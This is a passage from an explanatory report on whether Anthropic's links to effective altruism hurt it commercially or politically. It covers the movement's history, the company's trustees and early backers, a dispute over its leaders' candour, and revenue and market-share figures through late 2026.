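# Whether the effective-altruism association cost Anthropic commercially or politically

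## How is Anthropic tied to effective altruism, and what would count as a cost?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models. Seven people founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The best known are the siblings Dario Amodei, its chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November that year.

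Several of Anthropic's founders, early staff, first backers and overseers had ties to effective altruism (EA), and few companies of its size have such close links to a philosophical movement. Opponents have held this against the company, including officials of the US administration that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026 and removed its products from the Pentagon's systems. These complaints don't by themselves show that the link cost Anthropic money or political standing. To judge whether it did, one has to know what the link consists of and what would count as a cost.

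### Effective altruism and the damage to its name

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and then acts on the answer (Giving What We Can, *What is effective altruism?*). *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces the practice to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Staff of that organisation and of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, coined the name in 2012 when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. The early work compared charities by how much good each dollar did. Part of the movement later made risks from advanced AI a priority, reasoning that a technology with some chance of killing everyone deserves attention long before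 it has hurt many people. Adherents who thought this way took jobs at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The movement's reputation first suffered serious damage because of its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he was getting rich in order to give the money away. He met MacAskill over lunch in 2012, according to *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026), and MacAskill became his moral adviser. In November 2022 FTX could not return its customers' deposits and went bankrupt. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. Some of the colleagues who took part in the fraud were also effective altruists, which made it harder to blame him alone. *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?* (Puel, 2026) describes the lasting impression that Bankman-Fried had used the philosophy to hide financial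 misconduct behind an appearance of virtue.

The second blow to effective altruism's reputation matters more to anyone thinking of investing in an AI company. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in his leadership. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism. Staff and investors revolted, and Altman was back within five days. Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that a few believers had nearly wrecked a valuable company for the sake of a doctrine. That explanation is at best partial. Two senior insiders, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, had raised concerns about Altman's honesty as well as his handling of safety, and the board could not have reached a majority without Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, who had no known ties to the movement. But the belief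 hurt the movement's reputation whether or not it was right. FTX had left effective altruists open to a charge of hypocrisy, and the OpenAI affair raised the fear that, as directors, they would put principle ahead of the business.

Effective altruism has had admirers since. *The Economist* put the movement on its cover in October 2026 and, as Puel notes, called it the most important idea of the century. The label may therefore have helped Anthropic with some audiences, and its effect on each one needs to be investigated.

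### People, trustees and money

Several people at Anthropic have long-standing, well-documented ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He wrote a guest post for the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator at the centre of the movement, and was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, its largest grant-maker. At that time he shared a house with Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded both organisations. Karnofsky is now married to Daniela Amodei and has worked on safety policy at Anthropic since January 2025. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, was the 67th person to sign the pledge and was once married to MacAskill. It is unclear how many other staff would call themselves effective altruists. One employee who does has written that they know many colleagues who do too, and that Anthropic is far closer in flavour to the movement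 than almost any other large firm, but far less so than an actual EA organisation.

Anthropic's most formal tie to effective altruism is through its governance. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. In 2023 it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it at the launch, only the Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries no claim on profits but lets the Trust elect and remove some of the directors. The number of directors it could elect was to rise in stages to a majority of the board within four years. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors.

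Who sits on the Trust has changed a good deal. The company's board picked the first five:

- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute;
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center and, like Amodei, a former adviser to Open Philanthropy;
- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and a former managing director of GiveWell;
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that had long received grants on GiveWell's recommendation;
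- Zach Robinson, then interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that housed EA projects, and later chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism itself.

By the spring of 2025 only Shah, Bahl and Robinson were left. At that point a critic could say, with little exaggeration, that people from effective altruism held the power to appoint Anthropic's directors. (Bahl is the doubtful case. She worked in global health before the movement existed, and taking its money does not make her a member.)

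Bahl and Robinson finished their terms in January 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. On 21 October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, listed four serving trustees: Shah, who chairs it; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke; and Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. Of the four, only Shah has worked for an EA organisation.

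The directors the Trust has chosen are even further from the movement. In October 2026 the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted four Trust seats on a board of seven. One was vacant, and the other three belonged to Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, who served in Donald Trump's first White House.

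The Trust's power in a crisis is uncertain. A few days before the company published its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, called the Trust opaque and criticized the continued secrecy of its governing terms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), required before it could sell shares to the public, confirmed that the Trust's directors are to form a majority of the board. It also gave the seven founders, through a company of their own, 50.1% of the votes on other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. If that is correct, investors worried about a repeat of OpenAI's 2023 crisis have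 less to fear than the Trust's origins would suggest.

Money also ties Anthropic to the movement. Donors from the movement and Bankman-Fried were early investors, and much more money may flow back. In a January 2026 essay, which NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth* summarises, Dario Amodei wrote that all the co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions, which the company would match. Puel cites a TechCrunch estimate that Anthropic could steer up to $156 billion towards philanthropy. Anthropic has separately promised 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund.

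Torres, a hostile critic, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its stock market listing to send billions to the movement. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects to the same prospect. Large gifts to EA causes are likely, given who the donors are. But promising to give wealth away does not commit a donor to EA causes, and Amodei's essay used the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the US government's programme against AIDS abroad, as its examples of good philanthropy, both of which are older than effective altruism.

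### The dispute over candour

Anthropic's leaders have never adopted the effective-altruist label, and in 2025 two of them played down the connection. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell said that she had met effective altruists at the company but that it was "not a theme of the organization".

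Readers who knew the history found these remarks odd. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, a contributor compared them with the pledges, the marriage, the investors and the trustees, three of whom then came from the movement's own circle. The contributor didn't mind the Amodeis refusing the label, but thought it dishonest to suggest that their ties were weak, and said that evasion about something so easy to check made the company harder to trust on matters nobody could check. Others added that Anthropic's president could hardly be unaware of a movement in which her husband had built two of the main institutions. Someone also found the couple's 2017 wedding website, where they said they were excited about effective altruism, though several participants thought it unfair to bring that up.

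The defenders had two good points. First, effective altruism can mean a set of ideas or a social group, and a person can hold the ideas after leaving the group or without ever joining it. The pledges were more than ten years old by then, and not every early signatory still feels at home in the movement. Second, the two quotations came to 44 words in a long article that described the EA links, so a reader of the whole article would not have been misled. The Anthropic employee mentioned above agreed that some of the criticism was uncharitable, but also thought the quotations were misleading on their own and wished the company were less evasive.

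That last view seems about right. Only Daniela Amodei can say whether she identifies with effective altruism, and there is no reason to doubt her when she says "I don't identify with it." "Outdated" is harder to defend, since the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of the company when Amodei said it. Later, in another magazine profile, she likened the relationship to that of people who "overlap with a political ideology" in some respects without belonging to a party. That comparison fits the documented ties far better than her first answer.

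The quarrel bears indirectly on the question of cost. If the company's leaders keep their distance from the name, they presumably think it a liability. But two offhand answers to a journalist are weak evidence of a policy, and the forum's contributors disagreed about whether outsiders cared. One guessed that perhaps a fifth of people in the technology industry had heard of effective altruism and that hardly any of them gave it much thought, so only its members and its bad-faith critics cared. Another replied that the name was well known and disliked in Silicon Valley's AI business. If the first was closer to the truth, the label can't have done much harm in 2025 among ordinary companies buying software. It could still have done harm among investors, rivals and officials, who are far fewer but can withhold a great deal from the company.

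### Cost as a comparison

The cost of the association is the gap between what happened to Anthropic and what would have happened to it without the association, everything else being equal. Take some outcome that can be measured, say a year's revenue or the number of its government contracts. Then

cost = (outcome without the association) − (outcome with it).

The second term can be observed, but the first is a counterfactual and always has to be estimated. A company whose sales rose tenfold still lost sales if they would otherwise have risen twelvefold, so growth alone does not show that the cost was zero. A lost contract alone does not show that there was a cost either, because the company might have lost it anyway. The cost can also be negative, meaning that the association helped. The employee on the forum believed it had helped on balance, but pointed out that much of the fiercest opposition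 to Anthropic also comes from effective altruists.

It is more useful to compare Anthropic with a version of itself that has the same people, models, warnings and contract terms but no public link to effective altruism. A broader comparison that removed every trace of the movement, including the founders' reasons for worrying about AI and the early backers who shared them, might leave no Anthropic to compare with. The narrower comparison isolates the effect of the public association. The effect of the ideas themselves is a separate and larger question.

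Torres and Shultz dislike effective altruism, and dislike Anthropic because of its ties to the movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. That is a criticism of effective altruism for its link with firms like Anthropic, and if people accept it, the damage falls on the movement. None of these writers awards contracts or drafts laws, so their criticism becomes a cost to Anthropic only when it influences a customer, investor, recruit, legislator or official who had something to give or refuse the company.

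### Four possible causes

When such a person does turn against the company, the EA label is one explanation among at least four. Each leaves different traces.

| Possible cause | What people would be objecting to | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| The EA label | Closeness to a movement they distrust | Decision-makers name EA before they act; hostility jumps after scandals elsewhere in the movement; a rival with the same conduct and no label escapes |
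| Safety reputation | Warnings about AI, limits on its use and support for regulation in general | The complaint is about "doomers" or scaremongering; any developer that warns as loudly gets the same treatment |
| Specific refusals and policy positions | One contract term, one bill, one public stance | The quarrel begins with the refusal and would end if the company gave way; a rival that refuses the same thing fares no better |
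| Partisan ties | Donations, hires and friendships on one side of politics | Treatment differs by party and changes when power changes hands; a rival with the same views and better connections escapes |

Searching critics' statements for the words "effective altruism" is the easiest of these checks to run and also the easiest to misread. By September 2026 it was easy to find officials using the term. Forlini reports attacks on the movement by name from the Department of War, its secretary, Pete Hegseth, and one of his under-secretaries. But Forlini also describes the attacks as a way for opponents of regulation to discredit a much wider public anxiety about AI. On that account, the officials already had their reason and chose the label because it was convenient. Without it they would have chosen another, so the cost of the label would be close to zero however often they used it. An official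 citing effective altruism while making a decision is better evidence of a cost than one citing it afterwards to defend the decision.

The label also seems to depend only loosely on formal ties. The head of the Centre for Effective Altruism and a trustee from Evidence Action both left Anthropic's Trust in January 2026, eight months before the hostility from officials that Forlini describes. The founders' histories and pledges had not changed, and people may have those in mind when they use the label. Still, this sequence gives little reason to think a company could shed the label by changing its trustees.

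Two of the causes, effective altruism and left-leaning politics, are hard to separate because they often occur together. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. A Republican official who distrusts Anthropic's people may be reacting to their philosophy or to their politics, and may not know which. A comparison with a developer that has Democratic connections but no EA history, or EA history but no Democratic connections, would help separate the two.

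Another difficulty is that effective altruism could cost Anthropic business indirectly, through the company's decisions. Suppose that effective altruism led the founders to fear the misuse of AI, that this fear led the company to refuse a contract term, and that the refusal lost it the contract. Effective altruism would then have cost Anthropic the contract, but the label would not have contributed, since a company that refused on religious or purely legal grounds would have lost the same contract. This distinction matters for other developers because a firm can easily keep quiet about its philosophy, but doing so won't prevent losses caused by what it refuses to do.

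The best way to judge whether the association hurt Anthropic is to compare it with its rivals, but the comparison has limits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and none is a clean control. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ effective altruists, so the contrast is between a strong association and a weak one. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each gave loud public warnings about AI within the same week, and President Trump quickly rejected the idea of an international slowdown. Anthropic got the same answer as OpenAI despite its stronger association. But this doesn't show that the association was harmless, because a president can turn down two companies for one reason and later punish only one of them for another.

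## How fast has Anthropic grown, and why do customers choose it?

Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February 2026 to $81 billion on 31 October. Such growth makes it unlikely that the link with effective altruism repelled customers in large numbers, though it could still hide a smaller loss. The reasons customers give for buying Claude, and when they came and left, are therefore better evidence than the growth.

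### Valuation and revenue since 2023

Run-rate revenue is a recent period's revenue scaled up to a year. Investors set Anthropic's valuation in each funding round until November 2026, and the stock market has set it daily since then.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | about $4 billion | close to nothing |
| Early 2024 | about $18 billion | about $100 million |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | a little over $1 billion |
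| September 2025 | $183 billion | over $5 billion |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | about $14 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | no new figure | $65 billion |
| 31 October 2026 | no new figure | $81 billion |
| 19 November 2026 | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | no new figure |
| 4 December 2026 | just over $2 trillion | no new figure |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come largely from press reports and are rougher than the later ones. A run rate also makes a growing company look bigger than its revenue to date does. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion, well under half of October's annual run rate. Both figures are right, but the nine-month total includes the winter, when the company was selling much less.

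Anthropic's valuation rose over this period because of its sales, which grew even faster. Investors therefore paid a lower multiple of run-rate revenue each time: about 37 in September 2025, about 27 in February 2026, about 21 in May, and about 19 in the November share sale.

### The share sale

In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling about a twentieth of the company at $83 a share. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion fully diluted, which includes shares that staff options and similar rights could still create. The sum raised was close to the $86.2 billion that SpaceX had raised in its own listing. Anthropic had hoped at least to match SpaceX's total, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026).

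Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97. That was still 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

The price then fell below $83. The shares traded as low as $73.85 in the last full week of November, then rose about 16% on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). By 3 December they had recovered all their losses and were about to enter the Nasdaq 100 (*IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026)). The next morning they reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 within twenty minutes of the opening, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%*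 (2026). At $114.44, they were 38% above the offer price.

A small discount is hard to detect in a stock that moves 16% in a day. If some investors valued Anthropic two or three per cent lower because they distrusted its philosophy, no one could tell from the first fortnight's trading.

### The third quarter

Anthropic's latest published accounts run to the end of September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $16,956 million, about twelve times the $1,382 million of a year earlier (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, calculated from the company's amended prospectus that revenue grew about 144% from the first quarter to the second, then 47% from the second to the third. The quarterly increase also fell in dollars, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

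Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It blamed the loss on $5.0 billion spent on computing capacity rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' charitable donations. The net loss was $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and its obligation to the noteholders grew as the company became more valuable. Excluding share-based pay and the charitable charges, the business earned about $2.5 billion, or 15% of its revenue.

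The donation charge is the only one of these items with a plausible connection to effective altruism. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter. But many companies match their employees' gifts, and staff can give to causes unrelated to the movement. The charge may be a cost of the founders' ideals, but it isn't a cost of the public link to effective altruism, because it would remain if that link disappeared and the same people kept running the company the same way.

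### The comparison with OpenAI

OpenAI is the closest comparison, though an imperfect one because it also employs effective altruists. It took in $10 billion in the third quarter, more than half of it from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. At the end of November, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its own target, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). Anthropic's was $81 billion a month earlier, which suggests a lead of more than 60%.

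Much of the lead comes from how the two developers count sales made through partners, mainly the big cloud computing companies. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30. A developer that counts the full sale records $100 of revenue and a $30 expense, while one that counts only its own share records $70 of revenue. Both end up with $70, but the first reports about 43% more revenue.

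Anthropic counts these sales in full, while OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion excludes the partners' share. In September 2026, many outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion. Axios reported in October, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, that this number had been adjusted upwards to match Anthropic's method. On a like-for-like basis, Anthropic leads by around 15%, with $81 billion to OpenAI's near $70 billion.

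Even the smaller lead is striking, because at the end of 2023 Anthropic was a minor supplier and OpenAI held half the business market. The effective-altruism association didn't stop Anthropic from overtaking a much better-known competitor. But this comparison can't show how much larger the lead would have been without the association. Anthropic could have lost several points of market share because of it and still led by 15%.

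### Rival measures of market share

No one has complete figures for what businesses spend on AI, so estimates of market share rely on surveys and payment records. The most quoted estimates appear in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report estimates how companies divide their spending on APIs, which let a company's own software call a model. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that, for the latest edition, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 American corporate decision-makers between 8 and 26 September.

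Ramp handles company cards and invoices, so it can see what its customers pay for. Its economist publishes a monthly count of the businesses that pay each developer, most recently for October (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

Another venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), polled 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue about their companies' spending for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out that the firm is an investor in OpenAI. A fourth measure, in Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, covers only which supplier's platform a company mainly uses to build its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

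| What it measures | Sample | Anthropic | OpenAI | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of API spending (Menlo Ventures) | nearly 400 US decision-makers, September 2026 | 55% | 31% | Menlo owns part of Anthropic |
| Share of businesses paying anything at all (Kharazian) | Ramp's customers, over 85,000 US businesses, October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | too many start-ups and technology firms |
| Share of model spending that executives expected in 2026 (The Decoder) | 100 executives, around the start of 2026 | 18% | 53% | Andreessen Horowitz owns part of OpenAI |
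| Main platform for agents (Marshall) | 162 enterprises, August 2026 | 11% | 33% | small sample |

Each investor's survey favours the company it has invested in, which is a reason for caution, but most of the disagreement probably comes from timing. OpenAI was ahead when the executives Andreessen Horowitz surveyed gave their answers. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) also puts OpenAI ahead in January 2026, when 35.9% of Ramp's customers paid OpenAI and 19.5% paid Anthropic. Anthropic passed OpenAI on that measure only in April, by 34.4% to 32.3% (Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026)). The executives' forecast was reasonable when they made it but badly out of date by the summer.

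Menlo's mid-2025 report put Anthropic at 32% and OpenAI at 25%, measured by how much companies used each model in live products (Menlo Ventures, 2025). Menlo's later figures for Anthropic, 40% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, are shares of spending, so joining the three numbers into one line would exaggerate how smooth the rise has been.

Ramp's count doesn't come from an investor, and it uses payment records instead of people's recollections. But it counts a firm with one cheap subscription the same as a firm spending millions. In the week ending 23 October, Anthropic's share of Ramp customers' spending on tokens (the chunks of text by which developers charge for their models) was 60.5%, much higher than its share of paying firms. The sample also leaves out many big companies, which manage their spending through other providers. Anthropic's revenue grew by roughly 15% in October, if its run rate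 is a month's revenue multiplied by twelve and SaaStr's estimate for August and September is right. Spending on Anthropic's tokens among Ramp's customers rose by only 0.5% that month, so a good deal of the company's business evidently lies outside the sample.

The agent survey is less favorable to Anthropic than the Ramp and Menlo data. Of 45 enterprises that used Anthropic's agent platform, only 17 made it their main one, compared with 52 of the 75 that used OpenAI's. Both findings can be true, because businesses can spend heavily on Claude while building their own software on another company's platform. They might do so because they expect to change models often, or because they are wary of depending on Anthropic, for whatever reason. The survey results don't show which explanation is right.

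Together, these measures make it very likely that Anthropic leads OpenAI in American business spending on AI models, though the size of the lead is uncertain. They also show Anthropic level with OpenAI or slightly ahead in the number of paying firms.

### What buyers say they want

The best survey evidence that safety attracts customers is two years old. In 2024 Menlo asked organisations why they changed models, and Willison (2024) quoted the results: 46% named security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason, and the top four answers are too close for their order to mean much. To a firm buying software, "security and safety" most naturally means avoiding leaked customer data and embarrassing output. A buyer could choose that answer without having heard the argument that AI might threaten humanity, or while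 rejecting it.

According to Menlo, Anthropic's share of the business market doubled from 12% to 24% in 2024 as some companies moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had become the best model available. National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports that Menlo concluded from the mid-2025 survey of 150 technical leaders that performance decides the choice of supplier. By 2026 the firm was summarizing this as "money follows capability". Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, added that no developer's lead is permanent, because new models keep appearing.

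Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in saying that the company wins on merit. But its repeated emphasis on quality makes its view somewhat more credible, because it could as easily have said that Anthropic wins on trust. That would be a more comfortable belief for a shareholder, since rivals can copy a good model faster than a good reputation.

### When customers came and went

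Anthropic's association with effective altruism changed little from month to month in 2025 and 2026. Its models changed constantly, and sales followed the models.

In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which could carry out complex, multi-step tasks with limited supervision. The following week, traffic from agents tripled on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It overtook human traffic in early February, after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. (Menlo, which reports these figures, also has a stake in OpenRouter.) Anthropic's share of Ramp's customers rose from 19.5% in January to 34.4% in April. This was its fastest gain in customers, and it happened in the same months that the company's quarrel with the Pentagon became public and brought some of the worst publicity in its history.

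But in August, Сизов (2026) reported in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. Kharazian said this was because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was very good and developers increasingly chose it, while Anthropic's top model, Fable 5, had disappointed. Mowshowitz also attributed Anthropic's weak third quarter to the models, writing that people had disliked several recent versions of Opus and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

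The evidence suggests that most customers neither chose Anthropic for its principles nor avoided it for its philosophy, since those motives should have made them slower to leave when a rival's model improved or to arrive when Claude was best. This makes a large loyal following or a large boycott improbable, though Anthropic's philosophy could still have reduced sales by a steady amount throughout.

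### Coding, and the few firms that matter

Most of the money comes from software engineering. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Menlo estimates that companies spend $34 billion a year on AI coding tools, and that spending on AI developers' own coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year. According to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude Enterprise users who didn't use Claude Code brought in under $75 a month on average, while the top 5% of those who did spent roughly twenty times as much.

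Spending is just as lopsided between companies. About 1% of the businesses on Ramp account for 80% of the total spent there on OpenAI and Anthropic, and firms in that top 1% spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month. Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 over the past year, including about 250 worth more than $10 million. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were now spending, as a group, about nine times as much.

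Kharazian describes the top 1% as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. People in these circles are the most likely to have heard of effective altruism and, according to one side of the forum argument about Anthropic's candour, they dislike it. Yet these companies also buy the most Claude. Some of these buyers presumably think poorly of the movement but have decided that it has nothing to do with whether the code works.

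However, the high retention figure covers only customers who have already signed, so it misses firms that ruled Anthropic out at the start. If the label did harm, it most likely did so in those first conversations. Ramp's adoption count is a better check because it includes firms that have never bought anything from Anthropic. It rose from under 1% in mid-2023 (VentureBeat, *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption*, 2026) to nearly 45%.

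### Price and restrictions

Price explains part of the slowdown. Anthropic told investors that price reductions and contractual discounts had lowered its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. SaaStr notes that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% against Opus 5, so a customer could pay far less for the same amount of work. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in the spring, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warned that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did the same tasks more cheaply and that switching between the two cost next to nothing. VentureBeat listed rising costs, a shortage of computing capacity and per-token pricing as the threats to Anthropic's lead, and did not list buyers' feelings about the company's beliefs.

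Customers who object to Anthropic can switch to another company's model without much trouble, so those who stay are not trapped. But when two models are about equally good and equally priced, a small dislike may be enough to decide which one a customer buys. The association with effective altruism is therefore more likely to have cost Anthropic sales in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had caught up, than in the spring, when Claude was plainly ahead for coding.

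The most specific complaint about restrictions is that Anthropic has to keep what customers send to Fable for 30 days. Anthropic's warning about this annoyed some customers, since companies don't like a supplier holding confidential material. Kharazian named the retention rules and the price as reasons for Fable 5's weak reception, and Mowshowitz mentions the same retention problem. Сизов thinks this explanation may be too simple, because Fable is an expensive model meant for a narrower set of jobs than an ordinary chatbot. The retention requirement still hurt Anthropic commercially, though it is hard to say how much. It is also hard to attribute that harm to effective altruism, because according to Kharazian the requirement came from regulators, and a customer's lawyer who objects to a supplier keeping the firm's documents for 30 days would object just as strongly whatever the supplier's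 philosophy.

SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, offers a rough comparison from the other side of politics. It had close ties to the Trump administration, and its shares fell after the Democrats won the November elections. Kharazian thought investors had overreacted, because he saw no evidence that businesses would stop buying for political reasons. In October the share of Ramp's customers paying SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, the biggest gain of any developer. One month's rise from a low base proves little, and it happened before the elections. Still, SpaceXAI, with its notorious right-wing owner, was selling well to the same sort of firm as Anthropic, with its reputation for left-leaning idealism, as one would expect if corporate buyers mostly ignore a developer's political reputation.

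### What a 5% loss would look like

Suppose the association had cost Anthropic 5% of its sales, so that in October it sold 95% of what it would have sold otherwise. The run rate without the association would then have been

$81 billion ÷ 0.95 ≈ $85 billion.

The missing $4 billion a year is around three times what Anthropic took in during the whole third quarter of 2025, but nobody could detect it from the growth figures. Anthropic's run rate climbed by that much in about 16 days at the average pace since February, and in a little over three weeks at the slower pace since July. Without the loss, the run rate might have reached $81 billion a little earlier in October instead of at the end of the month.

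A steady loss is even harder to detect. If the association had also cost 5% of sales in February, the run rate that month would have been $14.7 billion without it, rather than $14 billion. Growth from February to October would be just under sixfold in both cases, because the 5% cancels out. Growth rates can therefore reveal a big enough penalty that starts or gets worse during the period, but not one that was there all along, and the company has had ties to effective altruism since it was founded.

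Market share sets only a high upper limit on the damage. If Menlo is right that Anthropic has 55% of API spending, and if total spending would have been the same without the association, then the association can't have cost Anthropic more than 45% of the sales it would otherwise have made in that market. Nobody believes the loss was close to that, but a loss of 5% or even 10% is consistent with all the measures of share.

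The shortage of computing capacity makes any commercial loss even harder to estimate. For much of 2026 Anthropic had more demand than it had planned for, which is why it rented $5 billion of extra capacity at high prices in one quarter. When a supplier is short of capacity, a customer who stays away because of the effective-altruism label frees room for another who doesn't care, and total sales may hardly change. Any customer Anthropic lost in that quarter would also have been among the most expensive to serve. Losing offended buyers therefore probably reduced profit by less than it reduced revenue, at least while the shortage lasted.

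Better evidence would have to come from individual buyers, especially any shown to have preferred Anthropic's model and price but bought from someone else because of effective altruism. In published surveys, companies commonly cite security, price and performance as their reasons for choosing a model. If any cited effective altruism at all, too few did for it to appear among the main findings. Some customers hesitated after the Pentagon's decision, but they had a government action to worry about and might have hesitated just as much over a supplier with no ties to effective altruism.

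## Did the association help or hurt with investors, staff and partners?

Investors, employees and suppliers commit far more to Anthropic than a customer who buys Claude by the month, and they have to deal with its leaders for longer, so they presumably look harder at what those leaders believe. Effective altruism also helped Anthropic most visibly among these groups, by bringing it money and recruits at the start.

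### The first backers

In May 2021, Anthropic raised $124 million in its first large funding round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, took part. Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026) describes both men as well-known investors in effective-altruist circles.

Sam Bankman-Fried then put in four times as much through his trading firm, Alameda Research, which committed $500 million in October 2021. That became 44.54 million preferred shares in the next year's funding round, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). The shares were about 13.56% of a company with some 40 employees and no products on sale. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) gives Anthropic's valuation at the time as $3.4 billion.

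Shared beliefs helped bring in this money. Bankman-Fried and Dario Amodei moved in the same technology circles and worried about the same risks from powerful AI, and mutual acquaintances introduced them shortly after Amodei left OpenAI, according to *New York Times* reporting cited in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

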